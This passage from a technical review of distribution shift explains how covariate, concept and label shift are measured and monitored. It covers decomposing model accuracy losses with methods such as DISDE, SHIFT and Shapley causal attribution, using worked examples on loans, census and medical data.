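| Pure covariate shift | 0.223 / 0 | 0.073 / 0 | 0.30 / 0 |
| Pure concept shift | 0 / 0.030 | 0 / 0.010 | 0 / 0.075 |
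| Label shift | 0.003 / 0.023 | 0.001 / 0.007 | 0.033 / 0.065 |

The overall default rate rises by the same amount in every row, but the pure covariate shift is about seven times as large as the pure concept shift by the first two measures, and four times as large by the third. Anyone claiming that "most of the drift is in the inputs" therefore needs to name the measure. Total variation cannot be used to divide the drift into shares, because its parts do not sum to the total. For label shift, the parts sum to 0.098, but the distance between the joint distributions is only 0.075. These numbers are all calculated without the model, so they do not show how much accuracy it has lost.

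Unlike KL divergence, mutual information stays finite when new inputs appear, but their effect is counted entirely as covariate shift. For two periods of equal size, the total cannot exceed 1 bit. If the periods have no inputs in common, the period can be identified from the inputs alone, so the covariate term is 1 bit and the concept term is zero, even if every label has reversed. The limit is lower when the periods differ in size. If 90% of the cases come from one period, the total cannot exceed 0.47 bits. Comparisons across several pairs of periods should therefore give both periods in each pair equal weight.

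The concept term limits how well a single model can fit both periods. Federici and colleagues prove that the model's excess errors in the two periods must add up to at least I(Y;E|X)/(1 − α), where α is the smaller period's share of the data. Excess error is the KL divergence between the true label probabilities and the model's. For the pure concept shift in the table, the minimum is 0.02 bits, so a model that fits the reference period perfectly has an excess error of at least 0.02 bits in the current period.

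### Following drift over successive periods

Some data drift all the time, so a test for whether drift occurred will always be positive. Webb and colleagues recommend plotting the size of each change instead. For electricity prices in two Australian states, they compared the 30 days before each date with the 30 days after it. The change in P(X) jumped on 2 May 1997, when trading between the states began. Three of the five inputs had been constant until then. The class label, which records whether the price was above or below its recent average, drifted little throughout.

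In the airline data, the choice of period mattered more. P(X) changed a lot from day to day around weekends, but was almost identical in the first two full weeks. Later, the weekly changes in inputs grew, while the changes in the share of delayed flights shrank to almost nothing. Someone looking only at a plot of the inputs would have picked the wrong weeks for a change in punctuality.

These measurements need discrete data, so Webb and colleagues sorted each numeric feature into five bins. Five features give 3,125 possible combinations, but 30 days of half-hourly electricity data contain only 1,440 records. If records were spread evenly over the combinations, two samples from the same distribution would have a total variation distance of about 0.69 by chance. The researchers note that the distance approaches its maximum as features are added, so they also measure drift in single features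 and small groups. Maia Polo and colleagues found a similar weakness when they added irrelevant features to a simulation. With 4 features, a test based on binned total variation was no more powerful than DetectShift was with 400.

### Measuring concept shift when the inputs do not overlap

Webb and colleagues' formula compares P(Y|X) at the same input in both periods, so it has no definite value when some inputs are new. Suppose freelancers apply only in the current period, make up 20% of applicants and default 30% of the time. An analyst has to assume an old default rate for them, and they add between 0 and 0.14 to the average change over current applicants, depending on the rate chosen.

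Chen and Xia avoid this problem by pairing nearby old and new inputs. Their algorithm, DataShifts, finds the pairs by optimal transport, which can be pictured as moving piles of earth from the old inputs to the new ones. It chooses the plan that moves the earth the shortest total distance, with a small penalty that spreads each pile over several destinations and makes the best plan unique. Covariate shift is the total distance moved under this plan. Concept shift is the average distance between the label distributions at the two ends of each move.

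The distance between two periods' inputs is hard to estimate when there are many features, because even two samples from the same distribution lie far apart. The distance between such samples shrinks only in proportion to N^(−1/d), where N is the number of cases and d the number of features. With 20 features, halving it takes about a million times as much data. DataShifts therefore splits each period in half, measures the distance between the halves and uses it to correct the distance between the periods.

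The estimate of concept shift has no such correction. It compares the actual labels in each pair, and two applicants with the same default probability often have different outcomes. If nothing changed in the loan example and the algorithm paired only identical inputs, the estimate would still be 0.16. Under the pure concept shift it would be 0.21, although the true value rises from 0 to 0.075. Chen and Xia prove an upper limit on this bias, but for two unchanged periods of loans the limit is 0.57, too high to be much help. The bias disappears when the inputs determine the label exactly.

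They tested the algorithm on about 9,000 protein variants from 180 enzyme families. The task was to predict the temperature at which each variant loses its structure. They trained a small network on the 60 families that were easiest to predict and tested it on each of the other 120. Their estimated upper limit on the error, which adds the two shifts to the training error, was mostly just above the real test error. They attribute the network's failures to large concept shifts between families. That may be right, but noisy labels and distant pairs would raise the same estimate. On Colored MNIST, the limit followed the test error closely as training progressed. On the PACS images, it followed the trend but was much too high.

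Every result also depends on how one measures distance. Suppose the old data includes a 30-year-old applicant with an income of $40,000, and the new data includes a 60-year-old with $40,100 and a 31-year-old with $42,000. The 60-year-old is closer to the old applicant if income is in dollars, but the 31-year-old is closer if it is in thousands of dollars. The choice of unit therefore changes which people are paired and can change the measured concept shift. For images, Chen and Xia measure distance between a network's internal features, so retraining the network can change the measured drift even if the images stay the same.

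### Repeated tests

An analyst who runs an independent test every month at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year without drift. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest grouping a stream into batches and correcting for the number of tests. The simplest correction divides the 5% by 12, so a month's p-value must be below about 0.0042 to raise an alarm. With 100 artificial datasets, the smallest p-value that DetectShift can produce is 1/101, or about 0.0099, so it would need at least 240 datasets to be able to raise an alarm.

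Monitors that update after every case run thousands of overlapping tests. Prati and de Faria simulated streams without drift and used a threshold suited to a single check. Between 8% and 68% of the streams had at least one false alarm, depending on how quickly the monitor discounted old cases. They then used simulation to set a threshold that only 5% of streams without drift would cross at any point. In one setting, this threshold was 12.0 for streams of 1,000 cases and 20.8 for 3,000. A threshold that works for a short trial can therefore be far too low for a long deployment.

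### Alarms caused by class frequencies

Many monitors track only the model's error rate. But if a model has a higher error rate on one class than on the other, a change in class frequencies alone will change its overall error rate. Suppose it finds 90% of positive cases (its recall) and correctly classifies 70% of negative cases (its specificity). When the positive share falls from 50% to 10%, the overall error rate rises from 20% to 28%, even though the model's accuracy within each class hasn't changed. Prati and de Faria found that, for a classifier with these rates, label shift raised the false-alarm rate of DDM, a common error-rate detector, by up to 70 percentage points.

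The F1 score, which combines recall with the share of positive predictions that are correct, is even more sensitive to how common positive cases are. In another simulation, recall and specificity both stayed at 85% while the share of positive cases fell from 50% to 5%. Accuracy did not change, but F1 fell from 0.85 to 0.36.

To explain such changes, Prati and de Faria divide a change in a metric into a "concept term", which comes from recall and specificity, and a "prior term", which comes from the class frequencies. For accuracy, the split is exact:

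Δaccuracy = [π̄ · Δrecall + (1 − π̄) · Δspecificity] + (mean recall − mean specificity) · Δπ

π is the share of positive cases, π̄ and the other means are averages of the two periods, and Δ is the change between them. The bracket is the concept term. For F1 the formula is only approximate. Its error was about 1% of the change when the positive share fell from 50% to 40%, but 38% when it fell to 5%. Adding up many small steps between the two periods reduced the error to 3–5% for the larger changes.

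The names of the terms can mislead anyone who wants to separate changes in P(X) from changes in P(Y|X). For example, a rule might predict default for high-debt applicants and repayment for the rest. With default as the positive class, the rule's recall in the reference period is 60.0%, its specificity is 84.4% and its accuracy is 82%.

| Kind of change | New recall | New specificity | Change in accuracy (points) | Concept term | Prior term |
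|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure covariate shift | 85.7% | 57.6% | −19.5 | −19.6 | +0.1 |
| Pure concept shift | 54.3% | 87.3% | −0.5 | +1.7 | −2.2 |
| Label shift | 60.0% | 84.4% | −1.8 | 0 | −1.8 |

Almost all of the effect of the pure covariate shift appears in the "concept term", because a fixed model's recall and specificity depend on P(X|Y), which pure covariate shift can change. Label shift changes P(Y|X) but not P(X|Y), so it appears only in the "prior term". The formula separates label shift from other changes, as Prati and de Faria intended, but it does not separate covariate shift from concept shift.

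They recommend monitoring recall and specificity, updating recall only when a positive case arrives and specificity only when a negative case arrives. On simulated streams, label shift caused almost no extra false alarms with this method. The monitor detected 86% of sudden 20-point drops in specificity but only 53% of equally large drops in recall, because positive cases were often rare. It detected 19% of the drops in recall when there were about 25 positives after the change, and 85% when there were about 250. With more than two classes, specificity for one class can change when the other classes become more or less common, so they track how often the model confuses each true class with each of the others.

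The method was less successful on real records in their original order. With thresholds based on shuffled data, it raised alarms in 68–99% of electricity and airline streams to which the researchers had added no shift. Correcting for the similarity of neighbouring records removed some of these alarms, and Prati and de Faria attribute the rest to real changes in P(X|Y). Higher thresholds, based on streams in the original order, stopped the alarms but left the method almost unable to detect the changes the researchers had added.

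## Attributing a loss of accuracy to each change

The size of a shift poorly predicts how much accuracy a model loses. Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, ran a fixed tumour classifier on tissue images from two hospitals with unfamiliar scanners. By two standard measures, each hospital's images were about 25 times as far from the reference images as ordinary batches of reference images were. The classifier's AUC fell by about 0.25 at the first hospital but rose by 0.03 to 0.05 at the second, even though a third measure put the second hospital's images about twice as far from the reference images as the first's.

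If a model is wrong about 10% of every kind of input, changing the mix of inputs leaves its error rate at 10%. But if the loss has no upper limit, a small shift in the mix can greatly increase the average loss. Suppose 1% of a bank's loans shift from a type that loses nothing to a type that loses $100,000 per loan. The input distribution has hardly changed, but the average loss per loan rises by $1,000.

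### Changing one factor at a time

To split a rise in risk, an analyst can change the inputs while keeping the old labelling, then change the labelling. With R(x) for the conditional risk at x, and subscripts for the current and reference periods, this gives:

R_cur total − R_ref total = Σₓ [P_cur(x) − P_ref(x)] R_ref(x) + Σₓ P_cur(x) [R_cur(x) − R_ref(x)]

The first sum is the loss from the change in inputs, and the second is the loss from the change in labelling.

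Suppose there are two groups of cases, A and B, and the model gets worse on both while B becomes more common.

| Group | Share, reference | Share, current | Error rate, reference | Error rate, current |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| B | 20% | 50% | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The total error rate rises from 0.14 to 0.275, an increase of 0.135. Changing the mix first, with the old error rates, gives a total of 0.20, so the inputs account for 0.060 of the increase and the labelling for 0.075. But an analyst could equally well change the labelling first. The old mix with the new error rates also gives 0.20, so the labelling then accounts for 0.060 and the inputs for 0.075. Two analysts with the same data would therefore disagree about which change did more harm if they chose different orders.

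Either change alone would add 0.060 to the error rate. Together they add 0.015 more than the sum of their separate effects, because the group that grew is also the group whose error rate rose more. Applying the changes one at a time attributes this extra 0.015 to whichever change comes second.

Demographers had this problem long before machine learning. One town can have a higher death rate than another because its people are older, or because people of the same age die more often there. In 1955 the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for dividing such a difference between the two causes. The same method can divide a change in a model's loss, with inputs in place of age bands and conditional risks in place of death rates. One version weights each difference by the average of the two populations, which gives 0.0675 to each cause in the example. Another reports the interaction separately,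 which gives 0.060 to each cause and 0.015 to the interaction.

In 1973 the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published a version of this decomposition for wage gaps, using linear regression. It separates the part of a gap due to differences in workers' characteristics from the part due to differences in how the labour market rewards them. Oaxaca interpreted the second part as discrimination. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) shows that Kitagawa's method is a special case of the regression version, in which the outcome is yes or no and the explanatory variables are categories. The regression version also has the order problem, because the economist has to choose which group's coefficients to use as the reference.

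Averaging removes the dependence on order, but dividing the interaction equally is only a convention. Someone choosing a repair may care more about how much reversing each change alone would lower the current error rate, which is 0.075 for either change. These two reductions add up to more than the total loss, so they can't be treated as shares of it.

### The shared distribution

The two-step split also fails when some inputs occur in only one of the two periods. Changing the inputs first requires the old conditional risk at every current input, which is undefined for new kinds of input, such as the freelancers in the loan example. Changing the labelling first fails in the same way for inputs that have disappeared.

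Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, avoid this by comparing the labelling only on inputs that are reasonably common in both periods. Their method, DISDE (for "distribution shift decomposition"), constructs a shared distribution S over these inputs:

S(x) ∝ P_ref(x) P_cur(x) / (P_ref(x) + P_cur(x))

S is zero wherever either period has no data, and equals the two input distributions when they are the same. DISDE then moves from the reference period to the current one in three steps:

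- The reference-to-shared term, Σ [S(x) − P_ref(x)] R_ref(x), changes the inputs from the reference mix to the shared one under the old labelling.
- The labelling term, Σ S(x) [R_cur(x) − R_ref(x)], changes the labelling on the shared inputs.
- The shared-to-current term, Σ [P_cur(x) − S(x)] R_cur(x), changes the inputs from the shared mix to the current one under the new labelling.

In the example, S is about 68% A and 32% B. The error rate rises from 0.14 to 0.163, then to 0.229, then to 0.275, so the three terms are about 0.023, 0.066 and 0.046. The change in inputs accounts for the first and third terms, 0.069 in total, and the change in labelling accounts for the second, 0.066.

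Cai and colleagues associate a large reference-to-shared term with familiar hard cases becoming more common, and a large shared-to-current term with cases that were rare or absent in training. The example shows that this reading is loose, because neither group is new, yet the shared-to-current term is twice as large as the other input term. Part of the shared-to-current term also comes from the labelling, since it uses the new error rates. Cai and colleagues warn that the division between the two input terms can be somewhat arbitrary, so it is safer to add them together unless one is close to zero.

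### How DISDE estimates the terms

With only two groups, an analyst can calculate S from a table. With many features, the calculation needs a domain classifier:

1. Calculate the model's average loss on labelled cases from each period. The reference cases must be ones that the model did not train on.
2. Train a domain classifier on the inputs from both periods, and use it to give each case a probability π of being current. To avoid scoring cases that the classifier trained on, divide the data into folds and score each fold with a classifier trained on the others.
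3. Let α be the share of current cases in the pooled data. Give each reference case the weight π / [(1 − α)π + α(1 − π)] and each current case the weight (1 − π) / [(1 − α)π + α(1 − π)].
4. Calculate the weighted average loss for each period. These two averages estimate the old and new risk on the shared distribution.
5. Subtract consecutive figures to get the three terms.

When the periods are equally large, the weights are proportional to π for reference cases and 1 − π for current ones, where π is the classifier's estimate of the probability that a case is current. A case therefore gets the most weight when the classifier assigns a high probability to the wrong period. In the example, a perfect classifier gives members of A a 38% chance of being current and members of B a 71% chance. Both sets of weights stay between 0 and 1, whereas ordinary importance weights can become very large where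 reference cases are scarce, so that a few cases determine the result.

The split works for any loss that is an average over individual cases, such as the error rate or squared error, but it does not apply directly to the F1 score. Analysts can also replace X with, for example, a few chosen features, a network's internal features, or the label. Replacing X with the label lets them use the method to diagnose label shift.

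Confidence intervals come from the bootstrap, which repeats the estimation on random resamples of the data and records how much the results vary. Cai and colleagues prove that a version with half-size samples is valid for large datasets under some smoothness conditions. They recommend the ordinary version in practice because it is simpler and gave similar results. The ordinary version's standard errors were smaller than those from their theoretical formula in all nine comparisons they report, so the intervals may be slightly too narrow.

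Those comparisons come from tests on census records, in which a model predicts whether a person has a job. The researchers created the shifts themselves. In one test they withheld education, which affects employment and differs between the two states. The table shows the loss in percentage points, with ordinary bootstrap standard errors.

| Shift | Reference to shared | Labelling | Shared to current |
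|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia to Maryland, education withheld | 0.8 ± 0.7 | 6.3 ± 1.0 | 1.4 ± 0.7 |
| People aged 25 or under to all ages | 0.2 ± 0.4 | 0.0 ± 0.4 | 17.2 ± 0.3 |
| Too many people aged 25 or under to all ages | 2.0 ± 0.8 | 0.3 ± 1.0 | 5.2 ± 0.6 |

DISDE attributed most of the loss to the expected source each time, and Cai and colleagues used the results to choose repairs. The estimates are only modestly precise, though. In the last row, the data are compatible with a labelling loss from roughly −2 to 2 points.

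### What can go wrong with the estimate

When the two periods overlap poorly, the labelling term depends on very few cases. Suppose group A makes up 90% of the reference period and then vanishes, a new group C makes up 90% of the current period, and B is 10% of both. S then consists entirely of B. If the model's error rate on B stays at 0.20, the labelling term is zero, regardless of how the labelling would have changed for the other 90%. All the loss on C goes into the shared-to-current term. An analyst should therefore describe the shared cases and report how much of each period they represent. If the periods have no inputs in common, the split is undefined.

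**The choice of S** matters less, provided that S changes smoothly with the two distributions. Cai and colleagues consider two alternatives. One makes S proportional to the smaller of the two frequencies. The other adds the frequencies but drops any input that is too much more common in one period than in the other. Applied to the example with A and B, they give these results:

| Shared distribution | Share of A in S | Reference to shared | Labelling | Shared to current |
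|---|---|---|---|---|
| The standard choice | 68% | 0.023 | 0.066 | 0.046 |
| The smaller frequency | 71% | 0.017 | 0.064 | 0.054 |
| The sum, dropping inputs more than twice as common in one period | 100% | −0.040 | 0.050 | 0.125 |

B is 2.5 times as common in the current period, so the last method drops it. Raising the limit from two to three would include B and increase the labelling term to 0.0675. Results on the census data were also similar across definitions, except for the one with a cut-off, which the researchers advise against.

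A poor domain classifier can cause larger errors in the attribution. If it learns nothing and gives every case a 0.5 probability of being current, all weights are equal, the two weighted averages are the original error rates, and the whole loss of 0.135 is attributed to the change in labelling. An overconfident classifier can attribute too little to labelling. If it gives members of A a 20% chance of being current and members of B a 90% chance, the labelling term becomes −0.028, as though the change in labelling had made the model more accurate.

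Cai and colleagues recommend the checks that statisticians use for propensity scores, the equivalent probabilities in causal inference. One is calibration, which means that about 70% of cases with a score of 0.7 should be current. The classifier that gives everyone 0.5 passes this check, because half of the cases are current, but it fails a balance check. That check compares the weighted inputs from the two periods, which should look the same. Here the weighted reference cases would still be 80% A and the weighted current cases 50% A. The overconfident classifier also fails the balance check, with 47% A in the reference cases and 89% in the current cases.

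The theory behind the confidence intervals requires classifier settings that fit the data slightly more closely than is best for prediction. Cai and colleagues say there is no well-known, reliable way to choose such settings automatically.

### Satellite images and adversarial training

One test of DISDE compared two networks trained to recognise how people use land and buildings in satellite images. The training images dated from before 2013, and the test images dated from 2016 onwards and covered a different mix of regions. One network had ordinary training. The other used DANN (domain-adversarial neural network), a method that also trains on unlabelled images from the later period and is designed to learn features whose distribution is the same in both periods. DANN had not improved accuracy on the later images.

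Cai and colleagues applied the split to each network's own features, the numbers in its next-to-last layer. The losses are in percentage points of accuracy.

| Part of the loss | Ordinary training | DANN |
|---|---|---|
| Features, reference to shared | 2.82 | 0.25 |
| Labels for given features | −0.04 | 5.29 |
| Features, shared to current | 4.62 | 1.49 |
| Total | 7.40 | 7.03 |

DANN reduced the loss due to changes in the features from 7.44 points to 1.74, as its designers intended. But the loss due to changes in how those features were labelled rose by almost as much. The standard error for each labelling term was 0.40, so sampling noise does not explain this increase. This is the practical counterpart of the result by Zhao and colleagues, in which matching the input distributions turned a covariate shift into a concept shift.

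Both networks were given the same images and labels, so the 5.29 points cannot result from land use alone. They also reflect what DANN's features leave out. Some of the points may come from the measurement, because the domain classifier was a simple logistic regression and DANN is trained to make the periods hard to tell apart. Any remaining difference between the periods that the regression missed would count as a change in labelling.

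### Finding the affected groups and variables

An average change in accuracy can hide a large loss in one group, and gains in some groups can offset losses in others. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model for predicting hospital readmissions that is 85% accurate at one hospital and 83% accurate at another. A much larger drop for some patients could matter clinically even if the overall two-point drop does not.

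An earlier method from some of the same researchers estimated how much each variable contributed. In *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024) scored each variable by how well a shift in that variable alone would explain the differences in performance change between groups. These estimates need a lot of data. With the newer method, SHIFT, researchers instead test yes-or-no questions, which they can often answer with smaller datasets.

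The user first chooses the smallest group worth worrying about, say 5% of cases, and the largest acceptable loss, τ. SHIFT then tests two hypotheses about every group G of at least that size:

- Covariate shift costs the group no more than τ: E_cur[R_ref(X) | G] − E_ref[R_ref(X) | G] ≤ τ.
- Concept shift costs the group no more than τ: E_cur[R_cur(X) − R_ref(X) | G] ≤ τ.

This applies the two-step split within groups, starting with the inputs. Nobody can check every possible group, so SHIFT uses part of the data to find the group that seems worst affected and the rest to test whether that group's loss of accuracy is real.

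If SHIFT rejects either hypothesis, it looks for the variables responsible. For each variable, or set of variables, it constructs a hypothetical shift involving only them and tests whether this accounts for the loss in every group. It flags the variables whose explanation it cannot reject. A high p-value therefore leads to a flag, which is unusual and easy to misread. With little data, SHIFT can reject very few explanations, so it may flag many variables that had no effect. Singh and colleagues treat the flags as leads for an expert to check.

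In simulations with 8,000 cases from each source, the researchers confined the shift to a group with extreme values of one variable. SHIFT detected a harmful concept shift in 56% of datasets, and the better of two general-purpose tests did so in 26%. For covariate shift, the figures were 94% and 46%. The comparison favours SHIFT because it tests for harm within a group, which the other tests were not designed to do, but it still missed almost half of the concept shifts. In further simulations, it flagged the one variable that mattered and did not flag another whose shift was too small to have much effect.

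#### Insurance and readmissions

Singh and colleagues then trained a model on census data from Nebraska to predict who has public health insurance, and applied it to Louisiana. Accuracy fell by 13.7 points on average. SHIFT found a group, about half of the Louisiana cases, in which concept shift had a larger effect, with a fall of 19.4 points. Demographic variables could explain both the concept shift and the covariate shift.

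The researchers compared a targeted update, limited to this group and these variables, with retraining the model for everyone. Overall AUC was 69.2% for the original model, 73.0% after full retraining and 74.8% after the targeted update. The confidence intervals for the last two overlap considerably. In a group that full retraining had harmed, AUC was 41.8% after full retraining and 66.4% after the targeted update. This gap is weak evidence for the targeted update because the researchers picked the group for its poor results under full retraining, and both figures are uncertain by more than 15 points in either direction.

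The study of hospital readmissions is more convincing because it led to a cause that the researchers could verify. A model from an academic hospital lost 6.1 points of accuracy at a hospital that serves mainly disadvantaged patients. SHIFT's top variable for both kinds of shift was the number of visits to the emergency department. The researchers then found that the two hospitals had extracted this number from their records differently. After they corrected the discrepancy, the test for harmful covariate shift was no longer significant.

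Errors in recorded data are a general problem for attribution. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that predicts which users of a music service will cancel. It simulated a real decline in listening and, separately, a fault that recorded zero activity for half of the users. The inputs looked similar in both cases. After the real decline, reweighting old cases to match the new inputs predicted the model's F1 score to within 0.01 on average. After the fault, the same method had an error of 0.16, larger than the error of 0.09 from assuming that nothing had changed.

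The fault did not change users' true habits or their chance of cancelling. But a recorded zero no longer meant an inactive user, so P(Y|X) changed for the recorded inputs. DISDE or SHIFT could therefore attribute a loss to a change in labelling when an engineer could undo it by repairing a database. Leest and colleagues also point out that the size of a fault does not determine how much harm it does. Losing a whole group of columns may do far less harm than a short delay in updating one feature.

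### Attribution with a causal graph

*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) starts instead from a causal graph, a diagram of which variables directly affect which others. It treats the distribution of each variable given its direct causes as a separate mechanism that may have changed. It then reweights old cases to estimate what the model's loss would be if only a given set of mechanisms had changed.

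The result for each mechanism still depends on which others have already changed, so Zhang and colleagues average it over every possible order. This average is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint payoff. In the example with A and B, where the only mechanisms are inputs and labelling, it attributes 0.0675 to each, the same as Kitagawa's averages. With ten mechanisms there are 1,024 combinations to evaluate, so larger graphs need approximations.

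The graph affects the answer even when the data and the loss are the same. In the invented loan figures, the error rate of the rule that predicts default for high-debt applicants rises by 1.8 points under label shift. If applications affect default, the mechanisms are P(X) and P(Y|X). Changing the inputs first attributes 2.2 points to the inputs and −0.3 to the labelling, while the reverse order attributes 1.5 and 0.3, so the order determines even whether the change in labelling counts as raising or lowering the error rate. If default status instead determines what applications look like, the mechanisms are P(Y) and P(X|Y). Only P(Y) has changed, so it accounts for all 1.8 points. Zhang and colleagues make the same argument with a regression example, and note that the correct graph cannot in general be identified from data alone.

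The researchers tested the method on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, trained on hospitals in the American Midwest and applied to those in the South. To create a known shift, they removed some older patients from the training data. The method attributed 29.5% of the rise in squared error to age. When the researchers added older patients and retrained the model, the gap between the regions shrank by 36.6%. The two figures are fairly close, but the method explains the error of a fixed model and does not predict how much retraining will help.

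On the Camelyon17 tissue images, the method attributed most of the lost accuracy to the change in P(X). This result is less certain because the method uses no shared distribution and assumes that every new input could also have occurred in the old data. Guan and Zhou found that a simple classifier could readily tell new hospitals' images from the reference images. They used features from a different network, but if the overlap is equally poor here, the importance weights are unreliable.

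Two later papers extend this approach. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (Quintas-Martinez, Bahadori and colleagues, 2024) combines reweighting with regression, so that the estimate can remain correct when some of the fitted models are wrong. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues, 2025) applies Shapley values to models that outline multiple sclerosis lesions on brain scans. Experts draw the outlines used as labels, so a change of expert can produce concept shift even when the patients are the same.

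Gordaliza and colleagues measured performance by how much the model's outlines overlapped with the experts'. When the expert changed, they attributed 7.4% to the change in outlining and 1.6% to the scans. When the imaging centre changed, they attributed 6.5% to the scans and 2.6% to the outlining. The ranking is plausible in both cases, but the standard deviations ranged from 5.8 to 9.1 points, and there were only 53 patients. The researchers say the method still needs to be tested on artificial data for which the correct attribution is known.

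### A fixed order for credit scores

Banks often need a procedure that different reviewers will apply in the same way. Wang (2026), in *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration*, proposes one for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, which here compares the scores of good and bad borrowers. A higher value means that the scores separate the two better. The procedure has four steps, and stops as soon as it has explained enough of the decline:

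1. Use the bootstrap to check whether the decline is larger than sampling noise and exceeds the bank's limit, for example 20%.
2. Set aside loan products that exist in only one period. Reweight the reference loans to match the current mix of the remaining products, and compare the KS statistics again.
3. Use a domain classifier to reweight the reference loans further, so that the borrowers' other characteristics also match.
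4. Treat any remaining decline beyond the limit as a problem with the model, which may include a change in P(Y|X).

Wang tested the first three steps on simulated loans. In one test, the shares of two products changed from 70/30 to 30/70 and the KS statistic fell from 59.8% to 45.8%. After reweighting, only a 1.5% decline remained, so the procedure correctly stopped at the second step. In another, a high-risk group grew from 35% to 75% of borrowers and the statistic fell from 51.3% to 21.5%. Reweighting the old loans gave 20.7%, which correctly indicated covariate shift.

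A third test kept the inputs the same and weakened their link with default. The statistic fell from 74.6% to 27.3%, and reweighting left the reference value almost unchanged at 75.4%, so the procedure correctly moved on to the last step. But the domain classifier had an AUC of 0.644, when it should have been 0.5 because the two input distributions were identical. Wang considers 0.644 close to uninformative. However, a value that high on identical distributions often means the classifier has overfitted and is being scored on its own training data, and a bank could easily mistake it for real covariate shift.

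The fixed order makes reviews consistent, but the attribution still depends on that order. Inputs always come first, so any interaction with the labelling is counted in the last step. The stopping rule has the opposite bias, because it can end a review before anyone looks at the labelling. Suppose the statistic falls from 50% to 31%, and reweighting by product lowers the reference value to 37%. The remaining decline, from 37% to 31%, is a relative fall of 16%. This is below the 20% limit, so the review ends with changes in the product mix as the explanation, even though a change in P(Y|X) could have caused all of the last 6 points.

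## How much real drift is a change in labelling

Few researchers have divided losses of accuracy between input changes and labelling changes across many datasets. The main exception is the work of Liu, Wang and colleagues, who presented WhyShift, a collection of tabular datasets (data in rows and columns, such as census records), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* in 2023. They concluded that labelling changes (concept shift) cause most of the serious losses in such data. But nearly all of their comparisons are between places, and the few over time suggest that input changes cause more of the loss.

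### What WhyShift compared

Three of the five datasets come from the US census. Their tasks are to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, whether a young adult lived at the same address a year earlier, and whether a low-income person has public health insurance. The other two datasets are about the severity of traffic accidents and the length of taxi rides.

The researchers trained a model on one source, such as California, tested it on a target, such as another state, and used DISDE to break down the loss of accuracy. Their main count covers 169 source-target pairs, of which 166 compare places and three compare years. The table shows the pairs they chose as examples, including one where they changed the mix of ages to create a covariate shift.

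| Task and comparison | Accuracy lost (points) | Share due to concept shift | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Same address, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi rides, New York City to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public insurance, New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
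| Income, mostly younger to mostly older people (constructed) | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The last column measures how well a model's accuracy on the source predicts its accuracy on the target.

In the income comparison, the California and Puerto Rico samples have a similar mix of race and sex. White men, for example, make up 33% of the California sample and 35% of the Puerto Rico sample. But 41% of the Californians earn more than $50,000, compared with 11% of the Puerto Ricans. Liu and colleagues suggest that unrecorded economic and political factors explain such differences between places. They found that English proficiency was one such factor for this pair, and adding it as a variable cut the loss from 10.3 points to 2.1.

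### What the 80% and the 87% count

The 2023 paper gives two different figures for how often concept shift is the main source of accuracy loss. In the introduction, Liu and colleagues attribute the loss primarily to concept shift in 80% of the 169 pairs that lost more than 8 points of accuracy. In the results, they report that concept shift accounts for over half of the loss in 87.2% of such pairs, and over 60% of it in 70.2%.

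The number of pairs with large losses cannot be 169. The appendix gives 169 as the total number of pairs, and only 14 of the 50 comparisons that start from Californian incomes lost at least 5 points. So the 87.2% and 70.2% describe a smaller group, whose size the paper does not give. Neither percentage matches a whole number of pairs out of 169, but 41 and 33 out of 47 give both, as do 82 and 66 out of 94.

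The paper does not define the 80% separately. It may come from the table of all 22 settings in the benchmark, which counts pairs that lost more than 5 points. The table's entries add up to 350 pairs, and concept shift dominates in 280 of them, exactly 80%. But one row lists 31 pairs for a source with only 13 possible targets, so that total is unreliable too. A slide in a later talk by Namkoong, a member of the team, applies the 80% to all 169 pairs and leaves out the threshold.

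The 87.2% is therefore the better figure to quote, as long as the 8-point threshold is quoted with it. It is a share of pairs, not of lost accuracy, so a pair with 51% of its loss due to concept shift counts as much as a pair with 100%. The pairs are also not independent, because 50 of the 169 use the same model trained in Nebraska. If Nebraska's insurance rules were unusual, that alone could produce dozens of pairs with concept shift. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, a later, retitled version of the paper, still finds concept shift to be the most common kind but limits the finding to its own testbed.

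### The comparisons over time

In the New York insurance example, concept shift accounts for 13% of a 6.4-point loss, or about 0.8 points. Liu and colleagues also compared 2010 with 2014 and 2021, and made the same three comparisons for California. In four of the six comparisons, the loss was more than 5 points, and the change in inputs accounted for most of it.

Four comparisons on one task are weak evidence. The estimate of 0.8 points is also uncertain, since Cai and colleagues had standard errors of a similar size in their own census tests. It is surprisingly low, given that the 2014 Medicaid expansion changed who qualified for public insurance. Still, place and time could plausibly differ in this way. Moving a model to another state changes the local economy, laws and language all at once, whereas most of these change slowly within one state. The WhyShift figures for places are therefore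 a poor guide to drift over time in a single place.

### Does a better old score mean a better new one?

Earlier researchers, working mostly on images, found that when they plotted different models' accuracy on new (target) data against their accuracy on old (source) data, the points lay close to a straight line. A team could then choose the model with the best score on old data and expect it to do well on new data. Liu and colleagues checked for this pattern by training 22 algorithms with 200 settings each. R² is the share of the variation in target accuracy that a straight line can predict from source accuracy.

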